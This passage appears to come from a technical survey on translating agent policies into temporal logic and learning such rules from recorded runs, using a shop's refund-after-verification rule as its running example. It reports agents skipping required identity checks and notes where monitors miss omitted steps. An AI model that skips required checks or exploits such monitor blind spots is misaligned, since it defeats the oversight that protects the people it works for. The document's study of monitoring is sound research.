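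The benchmark covers three toy domains (Blocks World, Gripper and Floor Tile) and a subset of PDDL without time or numbers. A translator has to describe the objects, the starting state and the goal, which is quite different from stating a rule about the order of events. Checking the meaning of PDDL in other domains is still difficult. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could test for equivalent meaning only in the same three domains. In three others, it compared only the structure of the descriptions.

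### What grammars and examples add

Companies that don't want to send their policies to an outside provider may prefer to run a small model on their own computers. Andresel and colleagues tested ways of helping such models without retraining them. Their system, LTLGuard, can put the grammar of LTL in the prompt and, during generation, block any next symbol that the grammar doesn't allow. It can also search a collection of sentence–formula pairs for those most similar to the new sentence and add them to the prompt. The table shows the share of outputs with correct syntax and with correct meaning on 70 requirements.

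| Model | No help (syntax / meaning) | Grammar | Grammar and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% / 68.5% | 97.1% / 50.0% | 95.7% / 75.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion | 51.4% / 31.4% | 85.7% / 27.1% | 92.8% / 67.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 10.0% / 7.1% | 15.7% / 5.7% | 87.1% / 38.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, 4 billion | 47.1% / 24.2% | 55.7% / 15.7% | 90.0% / 60.0% |

With the grammar alone, all four models wrote formulas with better syntax but less accurate meaning. Much of the harm seems to come from including the grammar text in the prompt, since accuracy was even lower when the models had that text but were not forced to follow the grammar. Nearly all of the improvement in meaning came from the examples.

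Examples help more when they closely match the new sentence. On a harder set of 36 requirements, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.0%. Fifteen of the 36 had the same structure as an example in the collection, and when the researchers removed those examples, the score fell to 50.0%. Accepting other plausible readings raised that score to 63.9%, so some of the apparent errors were disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

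One such sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." It could mean that at least one of a and b is false, or that both are. When the collection contained a near-identical example, the model chose that example's reading. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the model's answer changed too. The shop could use this to settle its own ambiguities by storing "confirm before each payment" with the fresh formula, but a mistake in a stored formula would also carry over into the model's answers.

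LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, which can reveal errors that don't show up in any single formula. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The checker correctly reported a conflict, but it also showed that the model had mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as "there are no requests". The check can catch a translation error only when the error causes a contradiction. Neither reading of the confirmation rule conflicts with the shop's other rules, so the check would not reveal a wrong reading.

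### Why the scores differ so much

The tests behind the structure score of 100% and the meaning score of 27.8% differ more than the systems do, so the scores don't show that one system is far better than the other. VLTL-Bench contains only 43 distinct formulas, with the names and wording varied. To get more variety, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, randomly generated 897 formulas with different meanings and added rewritten versions of some. They translated each formula into English by fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase the results, which gave 5,900 sentence–formula pairs.

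In their results from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69.0% of the sentences correctly with examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 66.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.7%. These figures concern structure only, since the sentences already contain placeholders. The more complex the formula, the more often the models failed. Its size, the depth of nesting and the size of the corresponding automaton each predicted failure, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. This is a problem for the refund rule. With operators that refer to later steps, the shared reading is just ¬refund W confirm, but the fresh reading is

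(¬refund W confirm) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W confirm)).

The stricter policy forbids refunds before the first confirmation and, after each refund, forbids another until there is a new confirmation. So a model is more likely to get this policy wrong than the looser one.

Training also explains part of the difference. On 42 requirements from VLTL-Bench, Opus 4.7 scored 76.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 73.8%. Much smaller specialised translators reach 95% to 100% on that benchmark, probably because their training covered formulas of the same few shapes.

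Some benchmark sentences are also wrong. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they inspected only these failures, the corrections could only raise scores, and any faulty paraphrase that some model happened to match would have stayed in the benchmark.

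The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of model. Aruta and colleagues wanted to accept formulas that used different names for the same thing, so they had language models judge the answers. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.856 when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge and 0.634 when GPT-5.4 judged its own answers. The stricter judges mostly rejected answers for harmless changes of name, such as `patient_discharged` for `discharged`. Human experts reviewed disagreements between Llama and the two strictest judges, and sided with Llama 160 times and against it 26 times. However, a monitor can't evaluate `patient_discharged` unless someone has connected that name to an event.

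### Where accuracy stands now

The newest results, from November 2026, are in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. Schön, Banse and colleagues tested two recent large models and their own small translator, which has about 400 million parameters and runs on a laptop. They used three test sets: errands for a robot, such as fetching objects and taking photos; deeply nested formulas about coloured regions, drawn from the work of Bayat and colleagues; and commands for a rover that inspects mines.

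| Test set | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The large models had one run each, and GPT-6 Astra was run at a low reasoning setting. Current models correctly translate sentences with a familiar structure about nine times in ten or better, and unusual nested sentences about three times in four.

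The small translator does much of its work by choosing among options. For the errands and the rover, it answers fixed questions about each instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which place that is. Code then fills in patterns, many of them from the 1999 catalogue, and joins the results with "and". Every output is well formed, but the translator can be right only if the intended formula is among those it can build. It could build 674 of the 678 reference formulas for the errands, so nearly all of its errors there were wrong answers rather than missing patterns. No fixed list of questions would be enough for the nested formulas, so the translator builds them from the outside in, choosing one operator or proposition for each open position.

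All the systems received a list of candidate propositions with each instruction, so these scores leave out much of the difficulty of grounding. Bayat and colleagues tested something closer to the full task, with instructions to a robot that moves between coloured regions. Opus 4.7 scored 48.4% on these instructions, about 20 points below its score with placeholders. The 74.0% for Opus 5.5 also comes from sentences about coloured regions, but that test used a different selection of sentences and another prompt, so the two figures don't measure progress between the models.

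None of these test sets consists of rules for agents that call tools. They also use operators that refer to later steps and define a formula's meaning on runs that never end. A formula can be correct under that definition and wrong for an agent whose run ends. For example, the long version of the fresh reading above rejects the harmless run confirm, refund if the agent stops there, because X(…) is false at the last step of a finite run. Replacing X(…) with ¬X¬(…), which is true at the last step, fixes this. A benchmark that considers only endless runs treats the two versions as equivalent.

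Human review can catch some errors. An older system called nl2spec translated 44.4% of the 36 hard requirements correctly on its own, and 86.1% when a user could correct its translation of parts of the sentence. The user in that test knew what the formula was supposed to mean. For people who can't read formulas, Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate each formula back into English and ask the user to approve the result. The shared reading would come back as something like "always, if there is a refund, there has been a confirmation". A manager who wanted a new confirmation for every refund could easily approve that sentence, but would be more likely to notice the problem if shown a run with one confirmation and two refunds.

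## Learning a formula from recorded runs

A manager who can't read a formula can usually judge whether a particular run was acceptable. A program can then search for a formula that agrees with a set of these judgements, so nobody has to write the rule in English first. This avoids the ambiguity of a sentence like "confirm before each refund", but a small set of runs can be just as ambiguous because different formulas can agree with it.

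### The smallest formula that fits

Researchers call this task passive learning because the program works only with the traces it is given and can't ask about others. Neider and Roy define the input as a set P of good traces and a set N of bad ones, with no trace in both. The output is the smallest formula that is true on every trace in P and false on every trace in N.

The task is trivial if the formula does not have to be the smallest. For any pair of one good trace and one bad trace, a formula can describe the good trace at the first step where the two differ, with one X for each step before it. Joining these formulas with "and" across all the bad traces gives a formula that is true on that good trace and false on every bad one. Joining the resulting formulas with "or" across all the good traces gives one that is true on every good trace and false on every bad one.

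Suppose the shop's good runs are (verify, refund) and (lookup, verify, refund), and its bad runs are (refund) and (lookup, refund). The method gives

verify ∨ (lookup ∧ X verify).

This formula fits all four runs, but it only describes how the two good ones begin, so it rejects the harmless run (lookup, lookup, verify, refund). A small formula can't list runs one by one, so it has to describe something the good runs share, though that may still be the wrong feature.

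### How the answer changes with the runs

To compare formula sizes, we need a fixed set of operators and a way of counting. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, count every operator and every proposition as one, so F verify has size 2. Their operators refer only to the present and later steps. They include "release", where φ R ψ means that ψ is true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or to the end of the run if φ never is. In this language the shop's refund rule, G(refund → O verify), becomes verify R ¬refund, which has size 4 and means that no refund may occur until there has been a verification.

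Here is what a learner returns for the four runs above, and then as someone adds further runs one at a time.

| Runs | Smallest formula | Size | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four runs above | F verify | 2 | accepts (refund, verify) |
| plus bad run (refund, verify) | lookup U verify | 3 | rejects (lookup) |
| plus good run (lookup) | ¬(lookup U refund) or verify R ¬refund | 4 | the first accepts (confirm, refund) |
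| plus bad run (confirm, refund) | verify R ¬refund | 4 | none for the intended rule |

The first answer does not constrain order because the sample contains no late verification. The second gets the order right but is too narrow. It allows only lookups before the verification, and it requires every run to contain a verification, even when a customer just asks for a delivery date.

In the third row, ¬(lookup U refund) ties with the intended rule. It forbids runs that start with a refund, or with lookups followed by a refund. If the agent calls only `lookup`, `verify` and `refund`, the two formulas are equivalent, because the first call that isn't a lookup must then be a verification. But a run that starts by calling `confirm` and then immediately `refund` satisfies ¬(lookup U refund) and violates the intended rule, so labelling that run as bad breaks the tie.

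The sample still doesn't determine whether each refund needs a fresh verification, because none of its runs contains two refunds. The learner returned the looser rule only because it is shorter. If the shop wants the stricter rule, somebody has to add (verify, refund, refund) to the bad runs. In practice, the person who adds the informative runs already has a fairly clear idea of the rule.

### How programs search for the formula

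An early method, which Neider and Gavran published in 2018, hands the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true and false that satisfy a large propositional formula. As Neider and Roy describe it, the method constructs a propositional formula Φₙ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Φₙ has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of size n fits the sample. It has two parts:

- The syntax part describes the unknown formula as n connected nodes. Each node holds one operator or proposition and has at most two nodes below it.
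- The meaning part tracks whether each node is true at each step of each trace, following the definitions of the operators. It requires the top node to be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one.

For the shop's first four runs, Φ₁ has no solution, but Φ₂ has one, with F at the top node and verify below it. Since the solver has already ruled out every smaller size, the first formula it finds is a smallest one.

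This approach assumes every label is correct, so a single mislabelled run can force a longer and stranger formula. A later version by Gaglione and colleagues treats agreement with the labels as a soft constraint. The solver must still satisfy the syntax rules, but it can misclassify some runs and tries to keep that number as low as possible.

Other programs enumerate formulas from the smallest up. For speed, they store the truth of a formula on a trace as a row of bits, one for each step. On (lookup, verify, refund), the row for verify is 010. Shifting it one place left gives 100, the row for X verify. The row for F verify is 110. The programs can therefore evaluate a larger formula with only a few bit operations on the rows of its parts.

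The programs also keep only one of any group of formulas that have the same bits on every trace in the sample. For example, all four runs in the shop's first sample end with a refund, so F refund, G F refund and "true" have identical bits, and the program builds larger formulas from only one of them. Valizadeh and colleagues (2024) run this kind of search on a graphics processor, which handles many formulas in parallel. When a sample is too large, their program splits it, solves the parts and joins the answers with "and" or "or", but the resulting formula may not be the smallest.

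Even with these savings, there are soon too many formulas to enumerate. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives an upper bound of (4s + 20)ᵏ on the number of formulas up to size k, where s is the number of kinds of event and the operators are F, G, X, "and" and "or". For the shop's four tools, the bound is about 1.7 million at size 4 and 2.8 trillion at size 8. Bathie and colleagues found that full enumeration can't go much beyond size 8.

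A tool can build a larger formula by combining small ones that each separate some of the good runs from some of the bad ones. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot that empties office bins into a container. Their tool, Scarlet, can learn from one good run and one bad run that the robot must visit the office before the container. Two more bad runs follow that order but cross a wet area. A second small formula, G ¬wet ("never wet"), rules those out, and joining the two formulas with "and" separates all the good runs from the bad ones. Scarlet first looks for formulas that put events in a fixed order and then combines them. It can return a usable formula early and improve on it while it keeps running. Its formulas cannot include the operator "until".

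Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, applies the same idea more broadly. It enumerates all formulas up to size 8, including those with "until". If none fits, it tries to combine them with "or" and "and". To do this, it treats each formula as the set of runs on which it is true, and tries to build the set of good runs from these sets by union and intersection, a problem the researchers call Boolean set cover. A solution exists exactly when, for every good run and every bad run, some enumerated formula is true on the good one and false on the bad one. At this stage, only a formula's truth at the first step of each run matters, so many more formulas become duplicates. Removing them reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average in a sample of 780 tasks.

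Another approach limits the form of the formula in advance. With Texada, which Lemieux and colleagues released in 2015, the user supplies a template with blanks for the propositions, and the program finds which ways of filling them fit the runs. For example, the shop's two good runs contain three kinds of event, so there are six ways to fill the two blanks in the precedence pattern G(a → O b) with different events. Only the intended rule, G(refund → O verify), is true on both runs. This required no bad runs, but it depended on one of the good runs having no lookup. If every recorded run began with a lookup, "a refund needs an earlier lookup" and "a verification needs an earlier lookup" would also pass.

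### How hard the problem is

Finding the smallest formula is NP-complete in most versions of the problem. A program can quickly check whether a proposed formula fits, but no method can always find the smallest one quickly unless P = NP. Mascle and colleagues examined every combination of the operators F, G, X, "and" and "or" on finite traces, without negation or "until". With a fixed list of event types, the problem can be solved quickly only if the language contains none of four pairs: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", and G with "or". Otherwise it is NP-complete, even with two or three event types. Allowing a larger formula can still leave the problem hard. For formulas built from F and "and", with no fixed limit on the number of event types, getting within a factor of about ln n of the smallest size is NP-hard, where n is the number of runs.

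Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved a similar result for full LTL, including "until", on runs that never end. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a learning problem. Each variable x becomes two propositions, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". The good and bad runs, together with a limit on the formula's size, ensure that any formula that fits contains one proposition from each pair, and these propositions give a solution to the 3-SAT problem. Every run in this construction repeats the same step forever, so the difficulty comes from choosing the propositions, and order in time plays no part.

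These results concern the worst case, and practical tools do much better. Bathie and colleagues gathered 15,595 learning tasks and gave each tool 60 seconds per task. The runs mostly had 16, 32 or 64 steps. Tasks had 5, 20 or 100 good runs, and the number of bad runs also took one of three values. The graphics-processor program can't handle runs of 64 steps or more, so the researchers compared it with Bolt on the 11,038 tasks with shorter runs.

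| Tasks | Tool | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,595 | Bolt | 92% | 2.05 s |
| All 15,595 | Scarlet | 74% | 4.21 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Bolt | 93% | 2.56 s |
| 11,038 with shorter traces | Graphics-processor program | 99% | 2.48 s |

Bolt, which runs on an ordinary processor, was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were the same size or smaller in 98% of cases. In one very hard group of 500 tasks, each had a single good run and many bad runs that differed from it in only a few bits. Bolt solved 304 of these. It also solved all 81 tasks based on short, common formulas like those in the 1999 pattern catalogue, in less than a hundredth of a second on average. Computing time should therefore not prevent an agent from learning a rule as simple as the shop's.

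However, a task counted as solved if the tool found any formula that separated the good runs from the bad ones. The researchers generated the runs from known formulas but measured speed and size, not whether a tool recovered the original formula. By this standard, F verify is a solution for the shop's first four runs.

### Learning from good runs only

A company usually has many logs of ordinary work and few recorded violations. In some fields, collecting bad runs on purpose would be dangerous. But without bad runs, the problem as stated above has a useless solution, because "true" is a smallest formula that fits any set of good runs, and it permits every run.

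A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold shows that the difficulty goes beyond this. Suppose the shop either limits the number of refunds in a run or has no limit, and the good runs so far contain at most three. If a learner concludes that there is no limit but the true limit is three, no further good run will reveal the mistake. A learner that always guesses the largest number it has seen will eventually be right if there is a limit, but may keep revising its guess forever if there is none. Gold proved that no strategy succeeds in every such case, however many good runs the learner receives. A single bad run with four refunds would at least show that a limit exists.

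Roy and colleagues got around this by changing the question. As Neider and Roy explain, their learner takes a maximum size n and looks for a formula that is true on all the good runs, has size at most n, and is as specific as possible, meaning that no other fitting formula within the limit accepts strictly fewer runs. The learner starts with a formula that fits, uses it to generate a new run, and treats that run as bad, which pushes the search towards a more specific formula. It stops when no fitting formula within the limit is more specific than the one it has. Nobody has judged these artificial bad runs, so they don't show what the shop considers wrong.

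The size limit makes this possible. A given vocabulary has only finitely many formulas of size n or less, so Gold's argument no longer applies. If the intended rule is among them and every permitted run eventually appears in the logs, the learner ends up with a formula equivalent to that rule. Real logs are far from complete, so the choice of n has a large effect. For the shop's two good runs and n = 2, several formulas qualify, including F verify and F refund, but F refund would require the agent to pay a refund in every conversation. With a large enough n, the most specific formula lists the recorded runs and rejects all others.

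### Automata built from agents' traces

The most extensive test on language-model agents learns automata instead of formulas. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or serve customers. Their method works as follows:

1. Code reduces each message or tool call to one symbol, such as the name of the tool. The datasets have between 6 and 42 symbols each.
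2. The program arranges the runs in a tree, with a separate state for every distinct way that a run has begun.
3. It merges all states that have the same last symbol. This leaves one state per symbol plus a starting state, so the automata have between 7 and 43 states.
4. It removes any transition that occurred only once in the data, unless that is the only way to leave a state.

The resulting automaton records which symbols have started a run and which have directly followed which others. In LTLf, it is equivalent to a condition on the first step and a formula G(a → ¬X b) for every pair of symbols where b never directly follows a in the data. AgentPex's forbidden edges have the same form, but a language model derives them from the agent's instructions.

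An automaton of this kind can't express the refund rule, because its state records only the most recent action. Suppose the shop's agents sometimes work in the order (lookup, verify, refund) and sometimes in the order (verify, lookup, refund). Both orders obey the rule. But because the first starts with a lookup and the second has a refund directly after a lookup, the automaton also accepts (lookup, refund), even though no agent ever paid an unverified refund.

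Cho and colleagues also estimate how many runs the method needs. Suppose the complete automaton has r transitions and each of them occurs in at least a fraction p of runs. Then N independent runs reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ).

For the dataset from SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, the researchers take r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 100 · ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. The estimate rises to about 6,930 if the rarest transition occurs in one run in a thousand (p = 0.001). In the SWE-agent data, the core structure emerged within 80 runs, but rare commands kept appearing until about run 1,200. A monitor that blocked every unfamiliar transition would have blocked these commands when they first appeared.

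The automata did generalise well to new runs of the same system. On each dataset, agents' new runs followed known transitions for an average of at least 99.7% of their length before the first unknown transition. In the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, where the runs came from four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), automata built from one model's runs could follow another model's runs for 96% to 99% of their length. A single automaton built from all four models' runs could follow each model's runs completely, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation because each model's runs were used to build it. The models had the same tools, instructions and tasks, which evidently determine much of the order in which an agent acts.

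Cho and colleagues tested how much the automata exclude by altering real runs. The automata rejected at least 99.9% of runs with the steps shuffled. When a single step was deleted, they rejected only 80% of runs in the retail domain, 77% in the airline domain and 61% in telecom. Omissions are clearly a weak point, and a skipped identity check is one kind of omission. However, the test deleted steps of all kinds, so it doesn't give a detection rate for skipped checks.

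### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues then tested whether the automata could help predict which runs would fail. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. How closely a run followed the automaton predicted failure no better than guessing, scoring about 0.50. Failed runs used familiar transitions just as successful ones did. In τ²-bench, they built separate automata from the successful and failed runs, and the two had the same structure.

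The runs differed in how often agents took each transition, how many errors occurred in each state and how long the messages were. A classifier trained on such features scored 0.94 in the telecom domain and between 0.70 and 0.90 on the other eight datasets with usable labels. On ATBench, where the labels mark runs as safe or unsafe, it scored 0.89. So the logs contain information about failure and safety, but the classifier needed runs that were already labelled to extract it.

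A simpler monitor for SWE-agent flags runs that keep cycling through the same states. On average, it raised its alarm when runs were 32% complete. Its F1 score was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run, since 84% of the runs in the dataset fail. Its AUROC, a fairer measure, was 0.66 when runs were a quarter complete. That may be good enough for deciding which runs a person should look at, but it is far too low for blocking actions automatically.

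### Usual behaviour and permitted behaviour

All these methods start from a list of events, and many agents have no obvious one. An agent that types commands into a terminal may never type exactly the same command twice. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes categories for the commands and their results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and assigns every step to one of them. A standard algorithm then learns a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. The categories limit which rules can be learned. If the model put approved and rejected verifications in the same category, no learner could recover a rule that depends on the difference.

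The researchers applied this to an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers, running it 20 times on each of 12 machines. On one machine, the agent usually began by gathering information about the user or checking which commands it could run with administrator rights. Once it had discovered an exploitable setting, it took full control immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. Summaries of such chains also helped a much smaller model, which succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with the best kind of summary and 3 of 60 without any. The chains are evidently accurate enough to be useful, but one learned from authorised security tests could be identical to one learned from a real attack, because the owner's permission isn't recorded in the terminal.

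The same gap exists for less dramatic behaviour, such as the skipped identity checks that Sharma and colleagues found in o4-mini's runs. A learner that takes those runs as examples of good behaviour cannot identify the omissions as violations, and any formula that has to fit every run must allow them. A learner is also less likely to find a rule if agents break it often.

Conversely, a learned formula can forbid acceptable behaviour that is too rare to appear in the recorded runs. If no customer has yet asked the shop to cancel a refund, for example, a sufficiently specific formula will forbid cancellations, even though the shop may allow them.

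Some regularities would even be harmful as rules. In both of the shop's good runs, a refund follows the verification, so G(refund → O verify) and G(verify → F refund) both hold. The first formula protects the shop from paying people who aren't entitled to a refund, but the second would require the agent to pay every customer it checks, including those who fail the check.

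## Separating true rules from accidental ones

Software engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. Specification mining means inferring rules automatically from programs or their recorded runs, and *Mining Specifications* by Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) is an early example. In ordinary software the events are function calls, and a typical mined rule is that a program must close every file it opens. Miners also pick up many patterns that a correct program can break, and a monitor that enforces these raises false alarms.

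### How often the rules raise false alarms

Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues measured this in *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), which Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues later extended in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. They took 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from the documentation of Java's standard libraries, and 17 that a miner had inferred from recorded runs. A monitor checked the rules while 200 open-source projects ran their tests. The researchers then inspected some of the reported violations and sent the apparent bugs to the projects' developers.

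| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| False alarms, as a share of those classified | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that helped find a bug | 11 | 3 |

Some violations had the same cause, so the researchers reported 95 distinct bugs. Developers accepted 76, rejected 3 and had not yet answered on the rest. Only one of the 95 was found by a mined rule alone. The mined rules did this badly even though the researchers had already discarded 206 of the original 223 after a brief look. The discarded rules were too large to understand, concerned rarely used libraries or imposed a pointless order. Inspecting the violations and reporting the bugs took an estimated 1,200 hours.

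The hand-written rules also did badly, although people had derived them from official documentation. In a repeat with 18 larger projects and 161 hand-written rules, about 86% of violations were again false alarms. The rule with the most violations in the main study concerns iterators, which are objects that return the items of a list one at a time. Before each call to `next`, which fetches an item, the program must call `hasNext` to check that there is one. Researchers often use this rule as a textbook example, yet 150 of its 154 classified violations were false alarms. A program that has just added an item or checked the length of the list can safely call `next` without calling `hasNext`, but doing so still violates the rule.

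Other false alarms came from badly defined events. One rule requires a program to flush a data stream (write out anything still held in memory) before it reads the result. Checking this rule uncovered half of the real bugs in the table. But the monitor recognised only flush calls made through certain types of object, so it reported a violation when a program flushed the stream in another way. The rule had the same grounding problem even though people had written and reviewed it.

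Strong wording in the documentation was not a reliable sign of a true rule either. The people who wrote the rules had graded them by severity, partly from words such as "imperative". In the main study, rules graded as errors had a false-alarm rate of 91%, against 77% for those graded as warnings. In the repeat, the rates were 80% for errors and 88% for warnings. A tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt should therefore be careful about treating every "must" as a sign of a sound rule.

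These rates don't carry over directly to agents, because they depend on how often the monitored system misbehaves. Suppose a rule catches every bad run and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The share of its alarms that are false is 83% if 1% of runs are bad, but only 17% if 20% are bad. The Java projects had passed all their tests before monitoring began, so real violations were probably rare. For agents that often break their instructions, a smaller share of the same rules' alarms would be false.

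### Learning from better examples

Another way to measure a miner is to count false rules instead of false alarms. In *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), Le Goues and Weimer call a mined rule false if a program can break it and still be correct. They looked for rules of the form "whenever a happens, b must happen later". An earlier miner ranked such pairs by how consistently b followed a. On a million lines of Java, 13 of its 2,808 candidates were true rules, so 99.5% were false. Their own earlier miner, which focused particularly on mistakes in error-handling code, reduced this to 89%.

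Their next miner gives more weight to good code. It examines possible paths through the source code and scores each path on features such as how recently the code changed, how readable it is and how often the path is likely to run. Code that breaks a true rule contains a bug, so it should tend to score worse than code that follows the rule, whereas there should be no such difference if the rule is a coincidence.

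Two candidate rules from one program show how this works. The true rule required a program that had obtained read access to signal later that it had finished reading. The false rule paired two checks that had no necessary connection. The earlier miner ranked the two rules close together. But paths that followed the true rule had an average predicted frequency of 39%, compared with 4% for paths that broke it. For the false rule, the average was 31% for paths that followed it and 58% for paths that broke it, so the code that broke it was, if anything, more typical.

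With these features, the share of false rules fell to 63%. A stricter setting reduced it to 3%, or one false rule, but found only about a third as many true rules as the miner with 89% false rules. The quality of the paths mattered more than their number. When Le Goues and Weimer gave the older miner only the best quarter of the paths, it found 65% of the true rules it had found with all of them. It found 43% with a random quarter and 2% with the worst quarter.

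The one false rule left under the strict setting required every database transaction to end with a "commit", which saves the changes. A program may instead cancel the transaction, but the programs in the study rarely did. Good code almost always follows this rule, so giving more weight to good code can't reveal that it is false. The harmful rule G(verify → F refund) could survive the same way if most customers who ask the shop for a refund are entitled to one.

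It is also less clear what counts as a good example for agents. Knowing whether a run succeeded does not seem to be enough, because Cho and colleagues found that the automata they built from successful customer-service runs had the same structure as those they built from failed ones. A shop would need a measure closer to the rule itself, such as whether a supervisor had reviewed the run.

### Breaking the rule inside the program

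A more direct test is to break a mined rule on purpose and see whether anything goes wrong. In *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012), Gabel and Su define a true rule as one that is necessary for the program to work correctly. Their tool tests a rule such as "a must come before b" in three steps:

1. It runs the program's tests and records every call to a and b.
2. It changes the program so that a waits until b has finished. It chooses the shortest delay that breaks the rule, to disturb the rest of the program as little as possible.
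3. It runs the tests on the changed program. If they pass, the tool rejects the rule as unnecessary. If they fail, the rule is probably true.

In one program, a mined rule required the code to set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute. Reversing the order changed nothing, so the rule was a coincidence. In Lucene, a search library, the tool delayed a commit until after the program had closed the search index. Nothing crashed, but the index was corrupt and a later test failed, so a check for immediate errors alone would have missed the problem.

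Gabel and Su tested 7,848 mined rules from ten Java benchmark programs:

| Outcome | Rules | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool broke the rule and the tests passed | 4,303 | false |
| The program crashed before reaching the second call | 1,845 | false |
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | unimportant |
| The second call, the delayed call or a later test failed | 737 | true |

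The 4,303 rejections in the first row, 55% of the total, are the strongest evidence, because each comes with a program that breaks the rule and still passes its tests. Gabel and Su checked 25 of them by hand and found no mistakes. The experiments in the second row provide little evidence about whether the rule is true, because the program crashed before the tool had broken the rule.

The results depend on the tests. Suppose the shop's recorded runs all follow the order lookup, verify, refund, and a miner proposes two rules: a verification needs an earlier lookup, and a refund needs an earlier verification. Only the second is a real shop rule. But if the customer was entitled to the money, a test of the final records would pass with either pair of calls reversed, so the tool would reject both rules. This method can establish what the software needs to work, but the refund rule concerns what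 the shop allows.

### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

DICE, a tool that Kang and Lo (2020) describe in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, leaves the program unchanged and generates new tests for it. It first mines LTL rules with six templates, each relating two events. It then searches for a counterexample to each rule. The search starts with random tests, keeps those that come closest to breaking a rule, alters them and repeats. For a rule such as "a needs an earlier b", each run gets a score:

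| Run | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| breaks the rule | 0 |
| follows the rule, with both events in the required order | 0.33 |
| contains a or b but neither follows nor breaks the rule | 0.66 |
| contains neither event | 1 |

DICE's search ranks a run that follows the rule above one that has nothing to do with it, because the first already has the right events in it and may be only one change away from breaking the rule. Suppose a miner has inferred that a list can report "not empty" only after a successful call to `push`, which adds one item. Starting from a run that calls `push` and then reports "not empty", the search can replace `push` with `pushAll`, which adds several items. The list now reports "not empty" without any call to `push`, so DICE discards the rule.

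For three Java classes, human experts had marked every possible rule of these forms as true or false. DICE found counterexamples to an average of 580 of the 622 false rules per class, or 93%. The standard test generator it builds on failed to refute more than four times as many false rules as DICE did.

The targeted search made less difference to the final automata, each of which describes the correct use of a class. Over 11 classes, the automata had an average F1 of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 68.4 for the previous leading miner. DICE's miner still scored 84.1 with tests from the standard generator, so most of the gain came from the generator's more varied tests and the new miner.

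A new run is a counterexample only if it is acceptable behaviour. DICE has no person to judge that, so it ignores a call that raises an error and everything after it, and it discards runs that leave files or connections open. This is a reasonable substitute for a list or a data stream, but it would be a bad one for the shop. If DICE generated a run that called `refund` without `verify`, and the tool paid the money without an error, DICE would discard the shop's rule. It would keep the rule only if the refund tool itself rejected unverified payments, which would make a monitor for that rule largely unnecessary.

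### Revising rules from people's verdicts

AutoSpec, a system for language-model agents (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, *AUTOSPEC*, 2026), gets this judgement from people. It starts with rules, normally ones that experts wrote for AgentSpec, and runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules combine ready-made tests of a single event, such as whether a command deletes files or a robot is near a hot stove. Each field has 16 to 24 of these tests. If any rule matches any event, the system classifies the whole run as unsafe.

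In the paper's main example, the only seed rule flags every network call, and there are 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs. Each round has four steps:

1. The system replays the labelled runs and collects the counterexamples. A safe run that it flags means that a rule is too strong, and an unsafe run that it misses means that the rules are too weak. In the first round, it wrongly flags nine safe runs in which a package manager, a program that installs software, uses the network.
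2. A solver uses inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples, to find the tests that best separate the missed unsafe runs from the wrongly flagged safe ones. It favours the smallest combination that works. In the first round, the telling test is whether the program is a package manager.
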